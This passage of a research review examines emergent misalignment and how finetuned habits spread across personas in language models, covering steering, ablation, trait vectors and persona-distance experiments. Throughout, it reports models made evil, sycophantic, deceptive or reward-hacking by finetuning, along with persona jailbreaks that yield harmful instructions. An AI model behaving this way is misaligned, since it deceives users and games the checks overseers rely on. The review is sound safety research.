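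However, in the study's main comparison, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign, which did happen in some versions where the documents were added late in training. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. This explanation is sensible, but the persona selection model doesn't predict it.

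Emergent misalignment can still occur after training on good AI documents, even if priors determine which character a model adopts. If the documents make a malicious character ten times less probable at the start, finetuning can offset this with one extra example that is ten times as likely to come from a malicious character as from a benign one.

Human characters can influence the Assistant too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In the training data, a user asked for a story and the Assistant wrote one. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The finetuned model did the same in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. With no such stories in the training set, the rate after an insult was 0.9%.

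This is surprising on the simplest reading of the persona selection model. The character answering the user is an assistant that writes a story on request, and writing the story is little evidence of how that assistant would react to an insult. The experimenters therefore suggest that their results may conflict with the persona selection model.

The finetuned Assistant also adopted more habits from characters that resembled it. In one dataset, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant mostly talked about bees, but it talked about crows more often when a system prompt made it dismissive. It also adopted more habits from characters at Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious universities.

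Marks and colleagues could accommodate this by saying that the stories change the model's predictions about helpful people in general, including the Assistant. But that changes the characters, whereas "persona selection" suggests a choice among characters already in the pretraining data, and presumably none of those responds to a prohibition by discussing bees. Resemblance between characters may be more useful than selection for predicting how behaviours spread, because an experimenter can vary it.

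### How much of the behaviour belongs to the Assistant

A post-trained model can also continue text in other voices, such as the user's. If post-training had only taught the model about the Assistant, the Assistant's preferences should have no effect on that text. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide the next task. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference held across 50 versions that changed the tasks and swapped which side of the coin went with which task. The pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

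A pure predictor would have no reason to think that coins favour the Assistant, so this is good evidence against the strictest form of conditioning. It is also a case of spread, because a preference trained into one character affected text in another's voice. Marks and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which correspond to different views of how complete their account is:

- **The shoggoth.** This view takes its name from a fictional alien monster and treats the Assistant as a mask. The language model underneath has goals of its own, and in this case it has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's.
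- **The narrative.** The model simulates a whole story around the Assistant, and has learned to write stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.
- **The operating system.** The model is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to the characters, but some of the Assistant's traits leak into everything it writes.

The persona selection model also describes an intermediate possibility called the router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. With the switch, the system would deceive users even though neither character is lying. Both solutions fit the training data equally well, but they would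 spread differently. A dishonest Alice might lie about other things, while the switch to Bob might affect only questions similar to those about the Olympics.

Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right. They see some evidence against a strong shoggoth, since post-trained models mostly behave like pretrained ones outside the chat format. For instance, when they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without that format, it continued the text as part of a computer file. They expect the account to weaken if longer post-training teaches models more from scratch, but saw no sign of this during 2025. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is less optimistic and describes persona theory as an incomplete model of present and future AI.

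Finetuning might also damage the model's ability to simulate characters. Costa and Vicente propose that in emergent misalignment, the model shifts towards bad characters and also loses the ability to keep different characters distinct and consistent. So if a model misbehaves under every assigned persona, the bad trait may have spread to all of them, or the model may have become worse at playing any of them.

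### Does the account predict anything?

In the LessWrong discussion, a critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well, and wanted predictions made in advance. Most insecure code comes from programmers who don't know any better, so if finetuning on it had left the model harmless, the theory's supporters could have said that the model correctly inferred an incompetent but well-meaning author.

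The post's author replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes, since the code contains an unrequested flaw every time. The author also argued that base rates don't matter because the comparison is with the same model before finetuning, so the account only has to predict an increase in malice. The bird names were a stronger reply, because it would be very hard to argue that archaic names suggest a modern author. The critic conceded that this example was harder to explain away.

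Both sides have a point, as some invented figures show. Suppose the model starts with a 70% probability that the code's writer is careful, 29% that the writer is careless and 1% that the writer is malicious. Suppose also that careful writers produce insecure code 1% of the time, careless writers 50% and malicious writers 90%. After one insecure example, the probability of malice rises to 5.6%, but the probability of carelessness is 90%. After six, malice is the most probable explanation. But if careless writers also produce insecure code 90% of the time, the probability of malice never exceeds 3.3%, however many examples follow. It rises in both cases, as the author said. Whether the result is a slightly worse assistant or one that would enslave humanity depends on how often careless writers produce insecure code, which nobody measured beforehand.

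Researchers could measure how strongly a finetuning dataset favours one kind of author over another by describing different authors to the pretrained model and recording the probability it assigns to each training answer under each description. They could then use the ratios of these probabilities to rank datasets by how much misalignment they should cause. If those rankings failed on new datasets, that would count heavily against the persona selection model.

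Some results already count against its broader forms. Subliminal learning works much more reliably between models with the same starting weights, but equally capable models should infer the same things about an author from a list of numbers, whatever their starting weights. Schreiber and Goldstein also found a delay between insecure coding and misalignment. If a malicious character were the model's main route to insecure code, the two should have appeared together.

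The persona selection model makes its least definite predictions about assigned personas. If a pirate persona is a separate character, training under a pirate prompt provides evidence about pirates and should leave the Assistant mostly unchanged. That matches Zhao and colleagues' finding that goblin behaviour learned under other prompts hardly spread. But goblin behaviour learned under the helpful-assistant prompt did spread, which separate characters wouldn't explain. Leakage of the Assistant's traits into other personas would explain it, and the coin-flip result suggests that such leakage exists. However, the theory doesn't predict how strong the leakage should be, so a rate of 5% under other prompts would have been as compatible with it as the 39.4% that Zhao and colleagues measured.

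## Internal trait directions and distance from the training data

Measurements inside the network might help predict how strongly a trait will spread from one character to another. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, 5,120 of them in Qwen2.5-14B. Some researchers look for a direction in these activations that tracks a trait such as malice. If finetuning shifts the activations for all of the model's answers along that direction, the trait should appear on all kinds of prompts. Others measure how far a test prompt's activations are from those of the training prompts, and expect the trained behaviour to weaken as that distance increases.

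### Finding a direction and testing it

To find a trait direction, experimenters collect some responses that show the trait and some that don't, average the activations over each group, and subtract:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

In a toy model with two numbers per token, evil responses might average (3, 1) and ordinary ones (1, 1), so v is (2, 0). Experimenters can then intervene on the activations h while the model writes. Steering adds a multiple of v, and ablation removes whatever part of h lies along v:

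steering: h → h + αv

ablation: h → h − (h · v̂) v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1. In the toy model, steering with α = 0.5 changes an ordinary activation from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and ablation changes an evil one from (3, 1) to (0, 1). Ablation leaves the first coordinate below its ordinary value of 1, so it can disturb normal behaviour as well as remove the trait.

If steering an ordinary model along a direction makes it evil, that direction is sufficient to produce the trait. Ablation shows that a misaligned model was relying on the direction if removing it makes the model behave well. Both tests need a control, because a large push in any direction can change what a model does. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) translated misalignment directions from one model family to another. Using them reduced code spillover, a side effect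 of training on insecure code, by 13 to 46 points, but random directions had about the same effect.

The subtraction also picks up everything else that differs between the two groups of responses. If the evil answers are shorter or contain more code, v will partly track length or code.

### Directions for evil and other traits

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which summarises work by Runjin Chen and colleagues, describes an automated version of this method. Given a trait's name and description, the method generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours, then subtracts one set of activations from the other to get a vector for the trait. Steering Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with the "evil" vector made them talk about unethical acts, and steering with the "sycophancy" vector made them flatter the user.

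By measuring how strongly training data activated each vector, the researchers could also predict fairly well which traits finetuning on a dataset would induce. In a test on real conversations, training on the samples that most activated the sycophancy vector produced the most sycophantic models, even after a language model had filtered out openly sycophantic answers.

Another experiment gives better evidence that finetuning uses these directions. When the researchers added the "evil" vector during training on bad data, the model was less evil after they stopped adding it. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine, because training doesn't have to make the model evil to fit the data if the added vector already does. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites the reverse experiment, in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the direction during training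 and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Steering with a random direction lowered misalignment. The reverse experiment had only one run per condition, but the two results fit together well.

Wang and colleagues looked for directions in GPT-4o without naming a trait first. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a learned dictionary of 2.1 million. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after finetuning on bad data, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that gave the most control over misalignment.

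The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. The rise in its activity perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models. Its activity had risen when only 5% of the training data was bad, although misalignment first appeared in the tests at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

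"Toxic persona" was one of ten features involved. Many of the others tracked sarcasm or satire, and each dataset activated a different mixture. Obviously wrong advice activated features for satire and sarcastic fiction, subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement, and insecure code produced the most unusual mixture. Steering with "toxic persona" led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. In follow-up work, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that finetuning also weakened some features associated with the usual assistant, and that reactivating several of these could realign the model.

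The labels deserve some caution. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which uses a similar search, chose features partly by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mentioned jailbreaks, harmful content or mockery. Such a search will tend to find features that sound like bad characters. Steering can confirm that a feature affects behaviour, but not that "persona" is the right word for it.

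Soligo and colleagues made the strongest claim for a shared direction. They computed a direction by subtracting a misaligned model's activations on aligned answers from its activations on misaligned answers. Adding this direction to the activations of an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model induced misalignment, and ablating it realigned models finetuned on other datasets. Directions extracted from different misaligned models had cosine similarities above 0.8, whereas two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014 in absolute value. The direction was clearest in the middle layers, which is also where Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found steering most effective.

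### Bad character or bad content

A model finetuned on wrong advice could generalise from the false statements or from the evidence of a bad adviser. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on questions about health, careers and car maintenance, paired with either answers that GPT-5 wrote as an evil assistant or the incorrect advice from Wang and colleagues' experiments. The evil answers caused much more misalignment and moved the model's activations further along the "evil" vector. Larger movements were associated with more evil behaviour.

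Finetuning on evil answers also made the models much easier to exploit. In response to malicious requests framed to suit an evil character, Llama gave usable harmful instructions 76% of the time and Qwen 81%, compared with 1% and 0% before finetuning.

This supports the importance of character, but the comparison is uneven. The evil answers were openly malicious, so malicious answers elsewhere were much closer to what the models had been trained on. The incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment in these two models, although Wang and colleagues found a lot in GPT-4o, so the baseline may have been unusually weak. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that their vector evidence is correlational.

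*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* removes content from the comparison more neatly. It gave the original Qwen2.5-14B the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The words were identical, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Repeating this in four fields, including code, gave a set of four directions for each field. The sets had an overlap of 0.513, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

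The study then removed these directions from the activations throughout finetuning on bad data and, in a separate test, added them to the original model.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning on bad data | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No finetuning, with the persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

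This is the strongest evidence that a persona-like structure exists before finetuning and that misalignment depends on it. With the directions removed, however, the model also failed to learn the bad behaviour it was trained on, and adherence fell from 90% to zero. A model that can't represent a reckless speaker may be unable to give reckless advice in any field, including the one it was trained on, in which case the result would do little to explain why the advice spreads. Removing the directions only after finetuning cut misalignment by 36%, so by then most of it may have been produced in other ways. All of these results come from a single model.

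### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters more generally, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each role under five system prompts. They averaged the activations for each role, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

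The main direction was very similar in all three models. Reviewers, consultants and analysts were at one end, and ghosts, bards and hermits at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the extreme of its end, while on the next few directions it was somewhere in the middle. To get a direct measure, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as

mean activation of the default Assistant − mean activation over the other roles

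Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to claim a human name and a past. Qwen, asked to act as an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards it made them resist jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona, which otherwise worked 65% to 89% of the time. A gentler intervention, activation capping, acts only when a model drifts too far. It sets a minimum τ for the component along the axis and leaves any higher value alone:

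h → h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once reduced harmful responses to these jailbreaks by nearly 60% without impairing performance on four tests of ability.

A model's position on the axis is a fairly weak guide to whether it will do harm. Lu and colleagues had models play a role in one turn and then asked them a harmful question in the next. Position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

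Moving away from the Assistant persona is therefore different from becoming evil. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also found this difference. Its persona directions overlapped considerably with the Assistant direction, with an average cosine of 0.565, but removing only the part that didn't overlap still prevented all misalignment. Lu and colleagues did no finetuning, so their axis describes where characters are, but they did not test whether it predicts how a trained habit spreads.

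### Distance from the training prompts

The directions above track what changes in a finetuned model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked where these changes appear and whether the original model's activations could be used to predict this before finetuning.

They finetuned six models of 14 to 32 billion weights on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations, which gave twelve combinations of model and dataset. For test prompts, they drew 2,000 real requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They kept the 822 to which a small model with an evil system prompt gave an answer scoring above 50 out of 100 for evil, since a request that allows no evil answer can't reveal misalignment. They then measured each prompt's distance from the centre of the training data in the original model:

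distance = 1 − cosine similarity (activation on the test prompt, average activation on the training prompts)

After finetuning, prompts closer to the centre received more evil answers. The Spearman rank correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 and was clearly negative in all twelve combinations. In the original models it was only −0.07, so closer prompts did not already receive more evil answers.

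However, Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20 and correlated the bin averages, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the relationship is linear and the variation that distance doesn't explain is independent noise, a correlation of about −0.23 among individual prompts would be enough to give their average Pearson correlation of −0.72 among bins. Distance would then explain only about 5% of the variation between prompts. Li and colleagues also report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although the trend appeared across many layers.

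Some of the noise comes from scoring. The judge model's scores correlated at about 0.6 with human scores on 200 responses, and agreed about as well with the scores of two other judge models. Li and colleagues call this reliable, which seems too strong, but random scoring errors would weaken a real trend rather than create a false one.

A bigger problem is that distance may be confounded with how open-ended the prompts are. Li and colleagues had a language model rate how much freedom each prompt gave the respondent. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, so the trend could partly reflect how much room the prompts left for an evil answer. Insecure code showed no strong link of this kind, and the trend still appeared there. But some of the prompts closest to insecure code may themselves be requests for code, and a harmful answer to those would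 be the trained behaviour rather than a sign that it had spread.

Distance also failed as a predictor at a finer scale. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight standard misalignment questions, or paraphrased them. The random tokens hardly changed the meaning, but average evil scores varied by 52 to 74 points between versions of the same question. Distance predicted almost none of this variation, with correlations between −0.23 and +0.07. A direction fitted to the finetuned model's scores on other prompts did better, at +0.33 to +0.75, but fitting it requires a misaligned model. The variation is also difficult to explain with a persona account, because one would expect a settled character to change little when random tokens are added.

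### Spread from harmless data

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested the role of similarity more directly by using training data with nothing wrong in it. They finetuned four small models on, for example, advice about animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal, and then asked similarly worded questions about fairness between people. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, it never exceeded 2%.

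The training and test questions produced very similar activations in the original models, and finetuning shifted them in similar ways. To test whether the similarity mattered, Bakman and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the average test-question activation from the training activations during finetuning. This substantially reduced misalignment in most cases. The models also learned the training data slightly less well, with a final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, which may account for some of the reduction in misalignment.

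Their explanation extends the gradient-overlap argument to a single layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by weights W. A training step on example S changes W by η h_Sᵀ g, where g is the direction in which the layer's output should move to reduce the loss. The output for another prompt Q then changes by

h_Q × (η h_Sᵀ g) = η (h_Q · h_S) g

The similarity between the two inputs determines the size of the change, and g determines its direction. If g is the same for every training example, the steps add up to a change proportional to the similarity between h_Q and the average h_S. This similarity is the closeness that Li and colleagues measured, apart from the lengths of the vectors.

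The distance and trait-direction accounts can both be right, since they explain different things. Distance alone can't explain emergent misalignment, because it doesn't depend on the training responses. The secure and insecure code datasets have the same requests, and therefore the same centre, but different effects. The responses affect g, and the remaining dispute is over whether different bad datasets give roughly the same g.

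### Rewriting the data in another format

Li and colleagues argue that advice datasets resemble the standard test questions in form, since both consist of someone asking a chatbot for an opinion. To test whether this similarity matters, they rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a wrong answer about blood donation became a function with the wrong eligibility rule. They did the same with a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and turned insecure code into advice about coding. The code versions produced less misalignment than the advice versions for every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

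They then extracted misalignment directions from the finetuned models and compared them.

| Original model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | +0.80 |
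| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The high similarities that Soligo and colleagues reported therefore hold among chat-style datasets but not between those and code. Bakman and colleagues likewise found nearly unrelated directions for their three subjects. However, the 0.46 in the table is far above chance, and the 0.80 is remarkable because dangerous medical advice and bad taste in music have little in common beyond being things a decent assistant would not offer.

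Low cosines are also weaker evidence than they look. A direction extracted from a code-trained model may include the difference between code and prose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which held the text constant, found that code shared most of its persona directions with the other fields. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that, for directions representing tasks, cosine similarity barely predicted whether a direction would work in a new setting. Between 35% and 78% of pairs with a cosine above 0.8 transferred poorly.

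Li and colleagues' ablation test is stronger evidence because it measures behaviour. The Olmo model finetuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. A single universal direction can't explain these opposite effects, and the two directions aren't simply unrelated either, since removing an irrelevant direction should have had little effect. However, Li and colleagues report no control in which a random direction was ablated, so the increase might come from general disruption to the model.

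The persona selection model can account for the format results. Telling a patient something dangerous suggests a reckless or malicious adviser, while a wrong rule in a function could easily be an honest bug. The rewriting also changed more than the format. In Li and colleagues' example, the advice version of insecure code dismisses the safer option as "unnecessary fussiness", which reveals an attitude that the code alone does not.

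Results from Askin and colleagues are harder to reconcile with that reply, because a malicious character ought to be malicious across tasks. They found that misalignment transferred well between subjects when the task stayed the same, but much less well between tasks, even in similar subjects. For example, models finetuned on bad tutoring were much more misaligned on tutoring prompts than models finetuned on bad critiques.

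### Does this refute persona accounts?

Li and colleagues make their most direct argument by comparing finetuned models with ordinary ones playing an evil persona. To create the persona, they either told the original model to be evil or showed it eight evil answers to the standard questions. They then measured the correlation between evil and distance from the insecure-code training data on all 2,000 Chatbot Arena prompts.

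| Model | Finetuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.43 |

The average distance trend for an evil prompt was −0.08, but this average combines strong trends in opposite directions. In Olmo, the prompted persona followed distance as closely as the finetuned model did, while in Gemma the trend was reversed. This weakens the paper's conclusion that an evil prompt shows no distance trend and that emergent misalignment is therefore fundamentally different from a change of persona.

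The comparison is also less fair than it seems. The prompted models never saw the insecure code, so there was no reason for their behaviour to fade with distance from it. The model shown eight evil answers should become less evil with distance from those eight questions, but Li and colleagues didn't measure this. The comparison does show that finetuning on insecure code produces a different pattern from a general instruction to be evil.

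That rules out a complete and uniform switch to an evil character, but few people had proposed one. Most of the original finetuned GPT-4o's answers weren't misaligned, and Marks and colleagues claim only a shift in the Assistant's character. OpenAI describes a finetuned reasoning model that occasionally "misremembers" its role and takes on a misaligned one. Proponents of the persona accounts don't seem to have published a direct reply to Li and colleagues. They could accept nearly all of the data by saying that the model infers its character partly from the prompt, and that the bad character is most likely where the prompt resembles the training data.

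That defence is reasonable, but if resemblance to the training data determines where the character appears, then distance from that data predicts much of the spread, and the persona account mainly explains what spreads. The disagreement may also be partly due to differences in method. Li and colleagues changed all the weights in their twelve main models, while the misaligned models in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* were trained with adapters, which may be more likely to reuse an existing direction.

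Li and colleagues varied the user's request, whereas assigning a persona changes the system prompt and can leave the request unchanged. Distance seems to matter for personas too, since Zhao and colleagues found that habits trained under personas further from the default tended to spread less.

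## Training under one assigned persona and testing under others

Zhao and colleagues explain their results with a "persona hierarchy model". In this account, all contexts share a default persona, which still influences the model's answers when a prompt assigns another, "local" persona. Finetuning under a prompt that brings out the default persona therefore changes something all the personas share, and the behaviour spreads. If the prompt assigns a distant persona instead, finetuning mostly changes what is particular to that persona, so the behaviour stays with it.

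They state this only in words, but it fits easily into the gradient-overlap account. Suppose that a conversation with no system prompt uses only shared features, whose gradients have a total squared length of g². A persona prompt uses those features plus some of its own, with squared length l². The relative overlaps are then

train under the default, test under the persona: g² / g² = 1

train under the persona, test under the default: g² / (g² + l²)

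If l² is nine times g², training that adds 4 logits under the default also adds 4 under the persona, but training that adds 4 logits under the persona adds only 0.4 under the default. This matches the asymmetry in the goblin results if gradients are larger under distant personas, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether they are.

An experiment on harmful requests motivated the model. Zhao and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-4B without a system prompt to accept such requests. They then added either a safety prompt with instructions to refuse harmful requests or a malicious prompt with instructions to accept everything.

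| System prompt in the test | Original model accepts | Finetuned model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Safety | 0% | 26.2% |
| Malicious | 76.1% | 100% |

The safety prompt greatly reduced acceptance but did not bring it back to zero. Similarly, the original model still refused about a quarter of the time under the malicious prompt. Habits learned without a system prompt can therefore persist under one that contradicts them. But any account in which contexts share weights predicts some carry-over, so this experiment doesn't show that the default has a special role. Showing that would require a comparison with habits learned under other personas.

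### Fifteen prompts, four behaviours and two models

Zhao and colleagues made that comparison with 15 training prompts (their appendix lists 16). These included "You are a helpful assistant", a close copy of ChatGPT's Nerdy instruction, and roles such as a journalist, an angel, an amnesiac and an echo of extinct societies. One prompt was a string of random tokens. For each prompt, they trained separate rank-32 adapters for four behaviours:

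- **Goblins.** Every training answer mentions a goblin.
- **Short reasoning.** The training data are correct maths solutions that Qwen3-4B wrote when told to use fewer than 100 tokens.
- **Sycophancy.** In 1,000 examples, the assistant praises a user who has correctly worked out a greatest common divisor. The test is how often the model also confirms a wrong answer.
- **Reward hacking.** The training answers exploit whatever scoring method the request describes. The test counts programs that pass the visible checks but fail hidden ones.

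Doing this for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B gave 120 finetuned models, and each was tested on new requests under every prompt. Each behaviour had the same training examples under every prompt, which makes this a much cleaner test than the production goblin case. One flaw is that a model playing the nerdy mentor wrote the goblin answers. Under the nerdy prompt, the model would already tend to produce that style and only the goblins are new, whereas under other prompts the adapter may have to learn the style as well.

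To measure how far each prompt was from the default, they placed it before 10,000 passages of web text and averaged the activations at the last token of each passage. Calling that average μ,

persona distance = 1 − cosine similarity (μ with the prompt, μ with no system prompt)

They averaged this distance over a band of middle layers, 11 to 19 of Qwen's 36 and 6 to 14 of Llama's 32. The calculation uses only the original model and needs neither the finetuning data nor the test questions, so it can forecast the result before finetuning, unlike influence scores taken from a model that is already misaligned. The distance captures any effect a prompt has on how the model processes ordinary text, and even the random tokens get a persona vector, so "persona" is a loose term for what it measures.

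Behaviours trained under more distant prompts stayed narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The abstract describes this as a correlation with similarity, but the results in the body are for distance.) Distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may partly explain the higher figures. Zhao and colleagues treat the four behaviours as independent, but all four use the same prompts and distances, so each model's figure is based on only about 15 contexts.

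Another of their experiments suggests that a prompt's content matters as well as its strangeness. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice under four unusual system messages, then asked it general questions.

| System message during training | Misaligned answers under that message | Average under five other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |
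| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| "You are a homunculus…" | 67.0% | 27.7% |

Each of the four messages appeared in every training example, so any of them would have worked as a signal for when to misbehave. The only message that described a speaker confined the misalignment best. This favours an explanation based on personas over one based on unusual wording, but the evidence comes from a single persona, and 27.7% is still a lot of spread.

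### Which part of the input carries the behaviour

A chat model's input contains the system prompt, the user's message and then the assistant header, a few fixed tokens that mark where the answer begins. Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to find out which of these a trained behaviour depends on. As the finetuned model processed its input, they replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model on the same input. They replaced activations either at the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn, or at the assistant header. If the behaviour became rarer, the replaced activations had been helping to produce it.

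Patching the system prompt greatly reduced the goblin behaviour in the narrow models, while patching the header did little. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, where the goblin behaviour had spread, the reverse was true. Reward hacking depended more on the header in most models. For example, patching the header at layer 16 cut the rate from 72% to 46% in the helpful-assistant model. Across both behaviours, the narrower a model's behaviour was, the more it depended on the system prompt and the less on the header.

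The header is the same in every conversation, so a change that acts there can affect behaviour under every prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the header positions carry the influence of the default persona and the system prompt positions carry that of local ones. This is plausible, but the patching results are stronger evidence about where the influence acts than about whether it comes from a persona. A habit that depends on reading the word "nerdy" will disappear when the word does, whether or not a persona is involved. Nief and colleagues found a similar dependence on the name "Qwen", which hardly describes a personality. The header's activations can also vary between conversations, because they can draw on everything earlier in the input, including the system prompt.

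### Earlier training without a persona

If the default is shared, changing it first might affect how later behaviours spread. Zhao and colleagues tested this by finetuning Qwen3-4B in two stages, first with no system prompt and then under another prompt. The table shows the results when both stages taught the same behaviour. Each cell gives the rate under the second-stage prompt, followed by the average rate under the other prompts.

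| Training | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% / 46.4% | 60.5% / 52.3% | 74.2% / 64.5% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% / 0.4% | 67.1% / 46.1% | 78.0% / 27.0% |
| Both stages | 72.8% / 68.0% | 77.5% / 70.8% | 76.8% / 71.0% |

The narrowness of goblins fell from about 63 points to 4.8, partly because the first stage had already made goblins common under other prompts. The rate under those prompts is more informative: the second stage raised it from 46.4% to 68.0%, while the same training on a fresh model left it at 0.4%.

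Even this comparison is misleading, because a large change in logits can barely move a low rate. If the original model mentioned goblins once in 10,000 answers (an invented figure), reaching 0.4% would be a gain of 3.7 logits, while going from 46.4% to 68.0% is a gain of only 0.9. The second stage could have carried over more strongly in the fresh model without this being visible in the rates.

Pairs of different behaviours mostly avoid this problem. Training on goblins before sycophancy reduced the narrowness of the sycophancy from 20.7 points to 7.4. Earlier training reduced narrowness in every pair that Zhao and colleagues tried, though by varying amounts. Training on goblins also moved the second-stage prompts closer to the default, as the hierarchy model predicts.

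A less specific explanation, which doesn't require the default persona to be special, is that finetuning without personas makes a model worse at adopting any of them. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems without persona prompts and then scored how consistently it stayed in character. The score fell from 3.19 to 3.06 after reinforcement learning and to 2.53 after supervised finetuning. When they included varied persona prompts in the reinforcement learning, it rose to 3.41. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) also reports that models become harder to steer through their prompts as training pressure increases, and Costa and Vicente proposed that harmful finetuning similarly blurs personas. If a persona prompt has less effect after the first stage, the contexts differ less and later behaviours will spread more easily between them.

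### Moving one persona towards another

Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance deliberately. They first finetuned the model on 8,000 passages of web text so that its responses under one prompt matched those it would give under another, and then trained the target behaviours. When they aligned three prompts with the default in this way, narrowness fell for all three behaviours they tested. For reward hacking under the competitor prompt, it fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

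They ran several controls, mostly with the nerdy prompt, which they call the playful mentor. The last three columns give the narrowness, in points, of behaviours later trained under that prompt.

| Alignment before training | Playful mentor's distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful mentor to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
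| Playful mentor to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful mentor to angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful mentor to competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo to amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Aligning the playful mentor persona with the default made all three behaviours spread more widely than any other alignment did, and reward hacking was no longer narrow. This is the best evidence for the hierarchy model, because the experimenters themselves changed the distance between the two personas.

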